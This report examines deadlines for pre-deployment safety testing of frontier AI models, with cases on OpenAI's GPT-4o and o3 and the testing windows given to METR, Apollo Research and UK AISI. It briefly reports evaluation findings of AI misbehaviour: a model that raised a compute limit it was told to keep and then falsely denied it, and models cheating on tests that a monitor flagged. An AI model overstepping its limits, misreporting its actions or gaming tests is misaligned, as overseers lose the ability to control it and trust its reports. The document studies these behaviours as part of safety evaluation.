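# Deadlines for pre-deployment safety evaluations and how they are enforced

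## What a deadline on safety testing is, and what can follow when it expires

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models. Some also give early access to external evaluators, such as non-profit groups, specialist firms and government institutes. Testing can take from a few days to several weeks, and it has to be done before the launch, which the developer would often like to bring forward.

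Company policies, private contracts, voluntary codes and government orders all set periods for safety testing before deployment. Most of these periods are called deadlines, but some require a developer to wait before releasing a model, while others set the point after which it no longer has to wait. The length of a period, such as "30 days", doesn't show which kind it is or what happens if testing is unfinished when it ends.

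### What testers look for

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its evaluation team in November 2023. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, lists four areas of work. Testers examine whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology or attack computer systems. They study its effects on people and society, including how far it can manipulate beliefs. They check whether it can carry out long sequences of actions in ways that limit human oversight, and they try to get around the developer's safeguards.

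The methods differ a good deal in speed. In an automated test, software gives the model a set of questions, and a second model often grades the answers. In an agent test, the model receives tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden piece of text in a target computer system. In red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies are the slowest. In these, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI considered such studies too time-consuming to run for every risk.

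Companies usually test a model in two stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, describes how staff first measure whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help towards a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and test whether those work. External evaluators can repeat the company's tests, study the same question with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

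*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing as of December 2025 and found that participation was voluntary and that most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The few with early access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### Which steps take the time

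The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first usable access to a model and the date findings are due. Access is not usable if the login fails or the query limit is too low for the planned tests. Either problem uses up days without producing results. UK AISI also wants a version of the model without its trained refusals, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. It wants technical discussions with the developer's staff before and during the tests as well.

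Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may not be the final product. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models of this kind, which would allow more time for testing, but said it was an open question how similar a proxy must be to the final model.

Evaluators then set up the tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the steps in order: decide what to measure, choose the tests, write the protocol, experiment with elicitation, write the code, run it and debug it. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions. Evaluators can do part of this work before they see the model. UK AISI prepares its methods, baselines and a draft of its report in advance, and has them reviewed, so that testing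 can start on the first day of access. It cannot settle the final prompts and tool settings in advance, because those depend on the model.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training. It probably suffers more from a short window than any other step, because a tester who skimps on it still gets a score, but one lower than the model could have reached. The error can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, the non-profit evaluator METR found that changing the elicitation moved results on certain agent tasks much more than changing the model version did. In its 2024 guidelines, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could reach a reasonable standard of elicitation "within a month", and warned that the work was labour-intensive.

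Running the tests can take less time than checking and reporting the results. UK AISI planned three tiers of testing. The light, automated tests would take a few days, but quality checks and reporting would extend the whole process to one or two weeks. The standard tier, with manual elicitation and some expert probing, would take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tier would take several weeks. These were plans for an ideal process, drawn up for the models of that time, so they don't show how long the same work takes now. Under this structure, a worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so models that produce such results take longer to test. A fixed deadline that allows enough time for an unremarkable model can therefore be far too early for a dangerous one.

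When analysing results, evaluators must check whether the automatic grader agrees with human experts, and whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or a software fault. Repeating a test often uncovers errors in the original set-up, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, but it takes a lot of time and computing power.

If the testers find a problem that needs fixing, the developer changes the safeguards or trains the model further, and somebody then has to test the changed version. A schedule that allows only one round of testing leaves no time for this.

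Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses and usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. They base this argument on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and expert discussions, not on a controlled comparison of teams given different amounts of time. Charnock and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of a longer window. It ties up the developer's staff and may delay the launch, and the model may change so much during testing that the results describe a version nobody will use.

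### The five parts of a deadline

A deadline on safety testing has five parts: an event that starts the clock, a length, a party it binds, a rule for what happens when it expires, and someone who checks whether it was met. Written rules often leave out one or more of these.

The clock trigger is the event that starts the period. It may be the delivery of a model version or a set increase in the total computing power used in training. Some periods are counted back from a planned launch, so a late delivery shortens the testing time unless the launch is also delayed. A careful rule also specifies whether the clock restarts if the developer replaces the model with a newer checkpoint during testing.

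Length looks simple, but the unit matters. Twenty business days are four working weeks, or about 28 calendar days.

A testing period can bind the developer, who must give access or hold back a release, or it can bind the evaluator or a government reviewer, who must report in time. "Thirty days for testing" could mean either that a company must give its testers thirty days or that the testers must give the company an answer within thirty days.

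The expiry rule determines whether, if testing is unfinished when the period ends, the release goes ahead, waits, or depends on a decision by a named person or body. If no rule covers this, whoever controls the release decides, and that is normally the developer.

Anyone checking whether a testing deadline was met needs dates. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a timeline from the test runs to the release of results, and a statement of whether the evaluators tested the version released to the public. Few outsiders can reconstruct this information themselves. The usual public record is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards vary widely, often omit methods and sometimes do not name the outside testers.

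### A worked example

A minimum period is the time that must pass, or that a developer must offer to evaluators, before release. A maximum period is the longest that an evaluator or reviewer can expect a developer to delay release. A release condition is a finding that must be made or a safeguard that must be in place before release, however long that takes.

The following case is an illustration and describes no real model. A developer delivers a model to an external evaluator on Wednesday 1 March and wants to release it as soon as the rules permit. There are no public holidays, and the day of delivery counts as day 0. Three rules could apply, each on its own:

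- a minimum period of 20 business days, which must pass in full;
- a maximum period of 30 calendar days, during which the developer waits for the findings;
- a release condition that the evaluator has finished its tests and found no serious fault.

In one scenario, the evaluator finishes on day 12 (13 March) and finds nothing serious. In the other, it is still working on day 30 (31 March).

| Rule | Earliest release if testing ends on day 12 | Earliest release if testing is unfinished on day 30 |
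|---|---|---|
| 20-business-day minimum | 29 March | 29 March, with testing unfinished |
| 30-day maximum | 13 March | 31 March, with testing unfinished |
| Release condition | 13 March | No date; release waits |

The minimum and the maximum differ by only two calendar days but have opposite effects. When testing goes quickly, the minimum delays the release for 16 days after the evaluator has finished, while the maximum adds no delay. When testing goes slowly, the minimum guarantees the evaluator four weeks before the release, while the maximum limits the developer's wait. Both lengths come from real documents. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, and the American order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for voluntary government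 access of "up to 30 days" before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners.

Under the maximum, a developer in a hurry gains by answering the evaluator's questions promptly, because it can release the model as soon as the findings arrive. It has no such incentive under the minimum, because it must wait out the period anyway. Under either rule alone, a developer that fears the findings can answer slowly until the period runs out and then release the model with the tests unfinished.

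Small changes in a rule's wording can change the dates in the table. If the developer only has to offer the 20 business days, an evaluator who finishes on day 12 can waive the rest, and the developer can release the model on 13 March. If a rule combines the minimum with the release condition, the release date is 29 March in the quick case, and there is no date in the slow case. A fault discovered on day 12 would also remove the date from the bottom row, since the developer would first have to fix the model and have it retested. The same fault would not affect the dates under either of the other two rules on its own.

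### What makes a deadline hold

A deadline has force only if missing it has consequences. A regulator can fine a company if a statute gives it the power, though a fine normally comes after the release and does not recall a model that people have already downloaded. A court can order a company to halt a release or hand over records. Buyers can withhold contracts, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. Publication lets outsiders compare the testing time a company promised with the time testers received. Companies can also require a named executive or committee to approve each model before release, but the people approving it work for the company that wants to launch it. Reputation is the least binding of these means. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, compares developers on their use of external safety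 testing before release, and a company may care how it ranks. Where testing is voluntary, regulators and courts have little to enforce unless the developer has broken a contract or misled the public.

Many testing periods are only targets, which an organisation aims to meet but can miss without any automatic consequence. A target can help a team to plan, but it becomes a quota when managers put finishing on time ahead of what the work finds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

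Suppose a company judges its testing team by the share of reports delivered on time. At first, a high share may well reflect good preparation. Once promotions depend on it, the team has reason to drop the slow uplift study, leave failed runs unrepeated and choose tests that fit the schedule. The share stays high but no longer shows whether the testing was complete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators about a similar drift in automated testing, from the ability they set out to measure towards whatever a machine can easily score.

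Release conditions can have a similar problem. If the condition is a particular score on a particular test, a developer can train the model to pass that test without doing much to reduce the underlying danger.

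## OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3: launch dates that set the testing time

People familiar with the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, and o3, launched in April 2025, told reporters that the launch date determined how much time testers got. No law set a minimum testing period for either model. Most of the accounts are anonymous and OpenAI disputes parts of them, but the company has confirmed some central facts, including that it ran its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o in a single week.

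### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024. The launch was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had compressed this work into one week despite complaints from staff. Three people said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. This suggests that managers treated the result as settled, though it is weak evidence, since companies book events early and the staff expected the model to pass.

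In October 2024, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) gave a fuller account in Fortune magazine. One source said that the testing time was nine days and that staff had worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches to give them more time, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she told the safety teams that the date could not move. According to the sources, OpenAI had picked 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference on 14 May.

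Kahn and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had not finished or verified all of its testing by the launch. In a preliminary assessment, the safety team judged the model safe to release. Later, a researcher at the company found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do something. OpenAI had promised not to release any model it rated "high" or "critical" on a safety measure. Its published assessment rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other three categories as low. The company blamed the higher ratings on a flaw in the later tests, and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

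OpenAI's promise set a condition for release, but on 13 May the safety team had only a preliminary assessment for judging whether the model met it. OpenAI says the later tests were flawed, which would mean its staff were still working out how to measure persuasion after the public had the model. If the tests were sound, the company broke its own rule by releasing the model.

OpenAI defended the one-week test. A representative of its preparedness team told the Washington Post that a week had been enough to complete the work, though he conceded the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem and raised it with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities,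 at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued.

Preparation of this kind saves time, and the fallback let OpenAI act on a bad result without cancelling its event. But only an alarming finding would trigger the fallback, not an unfinished test, and the launch date stayed the same in either case.

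### How a fixed date takes time from testing

Testing gets cut short because it comes near the end of the work, after the launch date has been chosen. Managers choose the date, perhaps because of a rival's event or a funding round, then tell partners, prepare publicity and announce the launch. Each of these steps makes a postponement more expensive and more embarrassing. Meanwhile engineers are still training the model, and evaluators can rehearse but can't run the final tests until training ends. If it ends late, only testing and the review of the results remain before the launch, so the lost days come out of one or both.

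The review of GPT-4o was also short. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that examines test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

If a developer plans to hand over a model six weeks before a fixed launch date and training overruns by five weeks, the evaluators have one week left. If they were instead guaranteed at least six weeks from delivery, the same overrun would delay the launch by five weeks and leave the testing time unchanged.

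Cutting a six-week window to one week removes more than five-sixths of the testing time, because some work takes the same time however long the window is. If evaluators need three days to set up, they have 39 days to run and check tests in a six-week window, but only four in a one-week window. They can work longer hours, as OpenAI's staff did, or drop the slowest tests. A serious problem found on the last day is even harder to deal with, because fixing the model and testing it again would mean cancelling an event the company has already announced, and the person who reports the problem knows this.

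### o3, April 2025

After GPT-4o, Held said that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future, but the reported commitment did not specify a number of days. In September 2024 the company launched o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pushed to release it quickly, largely to impress investors, over the objections of many staff. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safeguards.

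In April 2025, a few days before the launch of o3, a more capable reasoning model, the Financial Times published a report on it by Cristina Criddle. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the report. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Staff and outside groups had recently had just days for their evaluations, and some o3 testers had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, had six months, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing.

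OpenAI replied that its testing took less time because it had become more efficient, partly through automation. It said that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance" of speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, also from April 2025, added that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. Experts would continue to carry out slower "deep dives" alongside the automated tests.

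OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, published on 16 April, gives this argument some support. One biological test used questions and marking rubrics that OpenAI had designed with the firm Gryphon Scientific, and an older model graded the answers after staff had checked its grading against an expert's. A hacking test used more than 100 public challenges, with 16 attempts at each. Tests like these take a long time to build, but staff can run them on the next model with little extra work.

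Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI noted in the same card that the biological test was "reaching saturation", meaning it could soon measure little further improvement. The company was investing in harder tests, which take time to design. It described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk, and it called its results a lower bound on what the models could do. When a model is that close to a threshold, even a small underestimate can change the rating, so thorough elicitation was especially important.

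Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised how OpenAI had handled its commitment to test customised versions of its models, for example by training one further on specialised virology data to see how much it could help a determined misuser. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent and with an older, weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a result for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed procedure for this kind of testing and that it was confident in its methods.

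OpenAI did train o3 further to create a "helpful-only" version that answers even unsafe requests. This training removes refusals but doesn't teach the model any virology. On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Adler welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI could rewrite the commitment it had to keep, and o3 was the first model it launched under the new version.

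### Checkpoints or the final model

Some of the Financial Times's sources objected that OpenAI had tested checkpoints and then updated them before release. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

The o3 system card supports part of each claim. OpenAI ran tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final automated round on the launch candidates. It gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates. But METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, and specialists tested image handling on several near-final ones, and OpenAI grouped those results together. At least some of the slower human work therefore covered earlier versions rather than the launch candidates.

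How much this matters depends on what changed between the tested version and the launched one. Further training can make a model more capable, or change when it refuses or how it behaves. Automated tests on the launch candidate would probably catch a large gain in a skill they already cover, but they are less likely to catch a new behaviour that a specialist would notice only by probing. OpenAI could let outsiders judge whether the versions were "basically identical" by publishing results from the same tests for both and describing the changes.

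OpenAI was already testing early versions of its models before 2025. Its system card for GPT-4 analysed two versions of the model, including an early one. Specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks also worked with early versions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Testers who start early can still check the final product by repeating the important human tests at the end, but only if the launch date leaves enough time.

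### What a shorter calendar shows about quality

The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 don't measure the same thing. Six months is how long testers had before GPT-4's release. A few days is how long some testers had with o3, and OpenAI had been running its own tests during training. By 2025 the company also had tests and experience from earlier models. The GPT-4 work was still incomplete after six months, as OpenAI left custom fine-tuning and image capabilities out of the scope of that system card.

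The longer period let testers return to the model as it changed. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, tested GPT-4 for bias with prompts in English and Farsi and found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities even in later versions (Financial Times, 2023). A tester who has only a few days with one version can't check whether the developer's changes have worked.

The dangerous capabilities that emerged after two months are the most direct evidence that time matters, but this evidence is weak because it comes from one unnamed tester and includes no details of the capabilities. The testers may have needed two months to learn how to elicit them, in which case a one-week window would have missed them. Or they may not have started the relevant tests until then, in which case they might have found them sooner with a better plan. Automation helps mainly with dangers that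 someone has already written a test for, so a short window is most likely to make testers miss the dangers they weren't expecting.

Testers found troubling behaviour in o3 and o4-mini before release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave a model 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when questioned, falsely answered that it had stayed within the original allowance. So the testing was more than a formality, despite the schedule. OpenAI has pointed out that hundreds of millions of people have used GPT-4o safely, but this doesn't settle whether the testing was adequate, because the same record would be expected if the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, however poorly it was tested. A fairer check would be to give comparable teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare what they found.

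### Who could have required more time

In 2024, nobody outside OpenAI had clear authority to extend the testing of GPT-4o. The company had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and a spokeswoman for President Biden said he expected companies to meet them. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch deadline* noted that companies were left to ensure their own compliance. OpenAI said it had complied by running extensive internal and external tests, and a promise to test doesn't obviously rule out testing for only a week.

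Little had changed by April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* noted that Britain and the United States still had no binding regulation on the matter. The relevant European duties were to take effect later that year. The British and American government institutes had early access to o3, but under voluntary arrangements that gave them no power to delay its release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could recommend further evaluation, but the company's leaders made the final decision. Murati had been able to delay launches but did not do so in May 2024. Employees could protest or leave. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has since chosen to wait, for instance in August 2026, when it delayed a model called Astra over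 fears that hackers could exploit it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes how the company works with outside testers. Some outside groups run their own evaluations, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own fields. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and, where it judged this necessary, access to versions with fewer safeguards or to the model's reasoning. It offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. The company did not commit to a minimum testing time.

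OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers must get written approval before publishing their work, and the contract terms are confidential. A tester whose contract allowed five days would therefore normally need OpenAI's consent to disclose that. In the o3 system card, OpenAI disclosed that METR's work had spanned 15 days, but gave no such figure for Apollo Research or the two government institutes.

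## METR and the UK AI Security Institute: how long outside testers get

External evaluators can't start work until a developer gives them an unreleased model, so the developer largely controls how long they have. Published testing periods for METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) range from less than a week to 15 days. Public accounts don't include a figure for several of the most important models of 2026.

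METR's access is better documented than Apollo Research's or UK AISI's because METR often describes it in its reports. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* says that Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022. METR tests how much AI systems can do without human help, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception, and UK AISI tests for a wider range of dangers.

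### How a window is agreed, and who can shorten it

METR and Apollo Research are private organisations with no power to demand a model. UK AISI is a government body but is in much the same position. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, it receives unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. The European Code of Practice asks its signatories to give evaluators adequate time. Otherwise, testers and developers negotiate how long testing lasts, and only the developer can say when the model will be ready.

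OpenAI's outside assessors first sign a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then usually gives them access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts to the model and collect its answers. How much the testers can do in the time also depends on what else the developer provides. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for the tests and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report after the testing. If a report is due by launch day, this kind of review leaves less time for testing.

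A developer can also shorten a window without changing its dates. METR published a log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint. The next day it received a version that showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI a list of questions, for example whether anyone had artificially suppressed the model's abilities.
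- On 7 November, a second checkpoint arrived. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November and said the next day that this checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again.
- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR calls this two weeks of work, but it had about two days to collect the results for the preliminary version. This is because the report's results date from after the bug warning, except where it clearly refers to the early checkpoint. METR could reuse the set-up from the previous week, and it may have added results later. OpenAI was right to report the bug. If the agreement had restarted the clock on 12 November, METR would have had another ten days and could have sent its draft on 22 November.

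Outside testers sometimes get no time with a model before launch. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that UK AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test other new models first. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

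Evaluators' own capacity can also limit testing. Barnes has said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, and an understaffed evaluator can't make full use of a long testing window, especially if several companies launch models at once. When METR tested a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent roughly one working day per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models. The DeepSeek and Qwen models were already public, so METR had no launch deadline to meet.

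### The windows on record

METR had 15 days to test o3, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's comment on that evaluation. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main sources are an indicator from the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers and miclchen's list of testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic describes METR's testing of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card.

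In the table, "undisclosed" means that the row's source doesn't give the length of access. The dates are launch dates, except for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which are dated by the report on their testing.

| Model | Evaluator | Length of access | Version tested | What the evaluator said about time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | A "relatively short time", with only simple tools; more elicitation could raise scores | OpenAI; TechCrunch |
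| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Apollo Research | Undisclosed | Early checkpoints and final candidates offered | No statement | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | UK AISI | Undisclosed | Early checkpoints and final candidates offered, plus early safeguards | No statement | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Nine outside groups, including all three | Longest for any group: over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Early checkpoints and final candidates | No statement | Future of Life Institute |
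| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | A week or less, from 22 September to launch on the 29th | Early snapshot | No statement | Future of Life Institute; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Pre-release snapshot | No statement | Charnock and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days from first access to draft report | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Could not complete a like-for-like comparison of different agent software | METR |
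| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No statement | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Undisclosed | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | No statement | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Undisclosed, but before release | Undisclosed | No statement | ITPro |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None | No access | ITPro |
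| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | UK AISI | Undisclosed; testing under way | Undisclosed | No statement | The Indian Express |

METR's 15 days, or about eleven working days, is the longest definite figure for any of the three evaluators. Earlier windows were shorter. METR received a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025, and it did most of its reported work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, in a single week. The most recent figure is from the biosecurity group SecureBio, which tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. These figures don't suggest that windows have grown, but there are too few to rule it out.

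Testing continued in 2026. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on its Mythos 5 model, released in June, were consistent with its own conclusions about automated AI research. In July, UK AISI judged Claude Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly protected business networks once it was inside them, a finding reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Readers can learn much more about what the evaluators found than about how thoroughly they had time to test.

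### Access levels and the cost of more time

Charnock and colleagues wrote their January 2026 paper partly to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary for this. They describe windows ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They then propose three access levels, which combine time with depth of access to the model and information about it:

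- At Access Level 1, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers and the model's reasoning. They can test earlier checkpoints and a version without refusals, and switch off the safety filters. They have at least 20 business days.
- At Access Level 2, they can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers. The minimum time is the same.
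- At Access Level 3, they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and they have more than 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, and the third for models with a sharp jump in ability or when the release decision depends on the results. All the definite windows in the table are too short even for the first level. Charnock and colleagues are not quite consistent about that level, because they set a minimum of 20 business days but also say that this level gives evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design new ones. The 20-day figure is their reading of the European Code, which they treat as setting a minimum.

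The paper also found no developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. However, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest window had exceeded five weeks, and the entry for Google gives more than three weeks and up to five. Both findings can be correct, because Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents and acknowledged that actual practice might differ. But xAI did not name its evaluators, so nobody else can check the figure with them.

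Longer windows take up more of a developer's staff time, which goes on negotiating terms, arranging secure access and supervising the work. The paper suggests that standard terms and a single contact person would reduce this. A developer that can't offer more time could instead offer deeper access. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities behind an answer need fewer runs to get a stable estimate. But this is a security risk, because the same data can help someone work out a model's size and design. Extra documents are less useful in a short window because the testers have no time to study them. Some faults, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, are very hard to find from the outside, even with plenty of time.

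### Twenty days and five: an illustration

Suppose an external evaluator wants to find out whether a new model can carry out a difficult cyberattack. We consider two cases in which the evaluator has the same staff, but 20 business days in one and five in the other. The figures below are invented, but the steps are typical.

| Step | 20-day window | 5-day window | What the shorter schedule leaves out |
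|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 3 days | 1 day | New tests designed for this model |
| Elicitation | 6 days | 1 day | Most comparisons of prompts and tools, and any extra training |
| Runs | 5 days | 1.5 days | Most repeat attempts |
| Analysis | 4 days | 1 day | Most of the reading of failed runs, and reruns of broken tests |
| Writing and review | 2 days | 0.5 days | A second draft after the developer's comments |

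When time is short, testers cut back most on elicitation. They reuse the prompts and tools that worked on the last model, which may not suit the new one. Until somebody investigates, a failure caused by a confusing prompt, a missing tool or a faulty test lowers the score like any other failure.

METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a sense of the size of this error. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The first estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then read many failed runs by hand and excluded seven problematic tasks, which raised the estimate by more than a quarter, to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change was too small to affect METR's conclusions. With one day for analysis, an evaluator might not find the faulty tasks.

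Having fewer runs has a similar effect. Suppose the model succeeds at the attack in 5% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the evaluator can make eight attempts a day. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With five days, the evaluator can make 40 attempts and has an 87% chance of seeing a success, but with a day and a half, the evaluator can make only 12 attempts and the chance falls to 46%. The evaluator would then be more likely than not to miss an attack that a patient attacker could achieve by continuing to try.

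Too little analysis can also make a model look more capable than it is. Models sometimes cheat on a test, such as by finding the hidden answers, and a careless tester would count this as a success. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success would have raised the estimated time horizon by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and considered neither figure robust. A short testing window can therefore lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. Underestimates are still more likely when elicitation is cut the most, and they are more dangerous if a developer uses the result to decide that a model needs no extra safeguards.

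### Which steps automation can shorten

OpenAI has defended its own shorter testing periods by pointing to automation, and the argument also holds for some steps of outside evaluations. Besides reusing its tasks, an evaluator can run many attempts in parallel, which would remove much of the difference in time between running 40 attempts and running 12, if the developer allows enough queries. Google gave its evaluators higher limits than its customers but still capped their use.

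Software can also do the first reading of the results. METR had an automated monitor based on GPT-5 check 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. It flagged 27, so METR's staff had to read only those transcripts, and they judged that 14 showed real cheating. The same monitor had caught 95% of a set of known cases.

Other steps are harder to speed up. Software can try many variations of a prompt, but a person has to think of a new approach when all of them fail. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it ran its expert red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot because they take longer. Evaluators also have to wait for the developer to answer questions, and METR waited five days for the most critical answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

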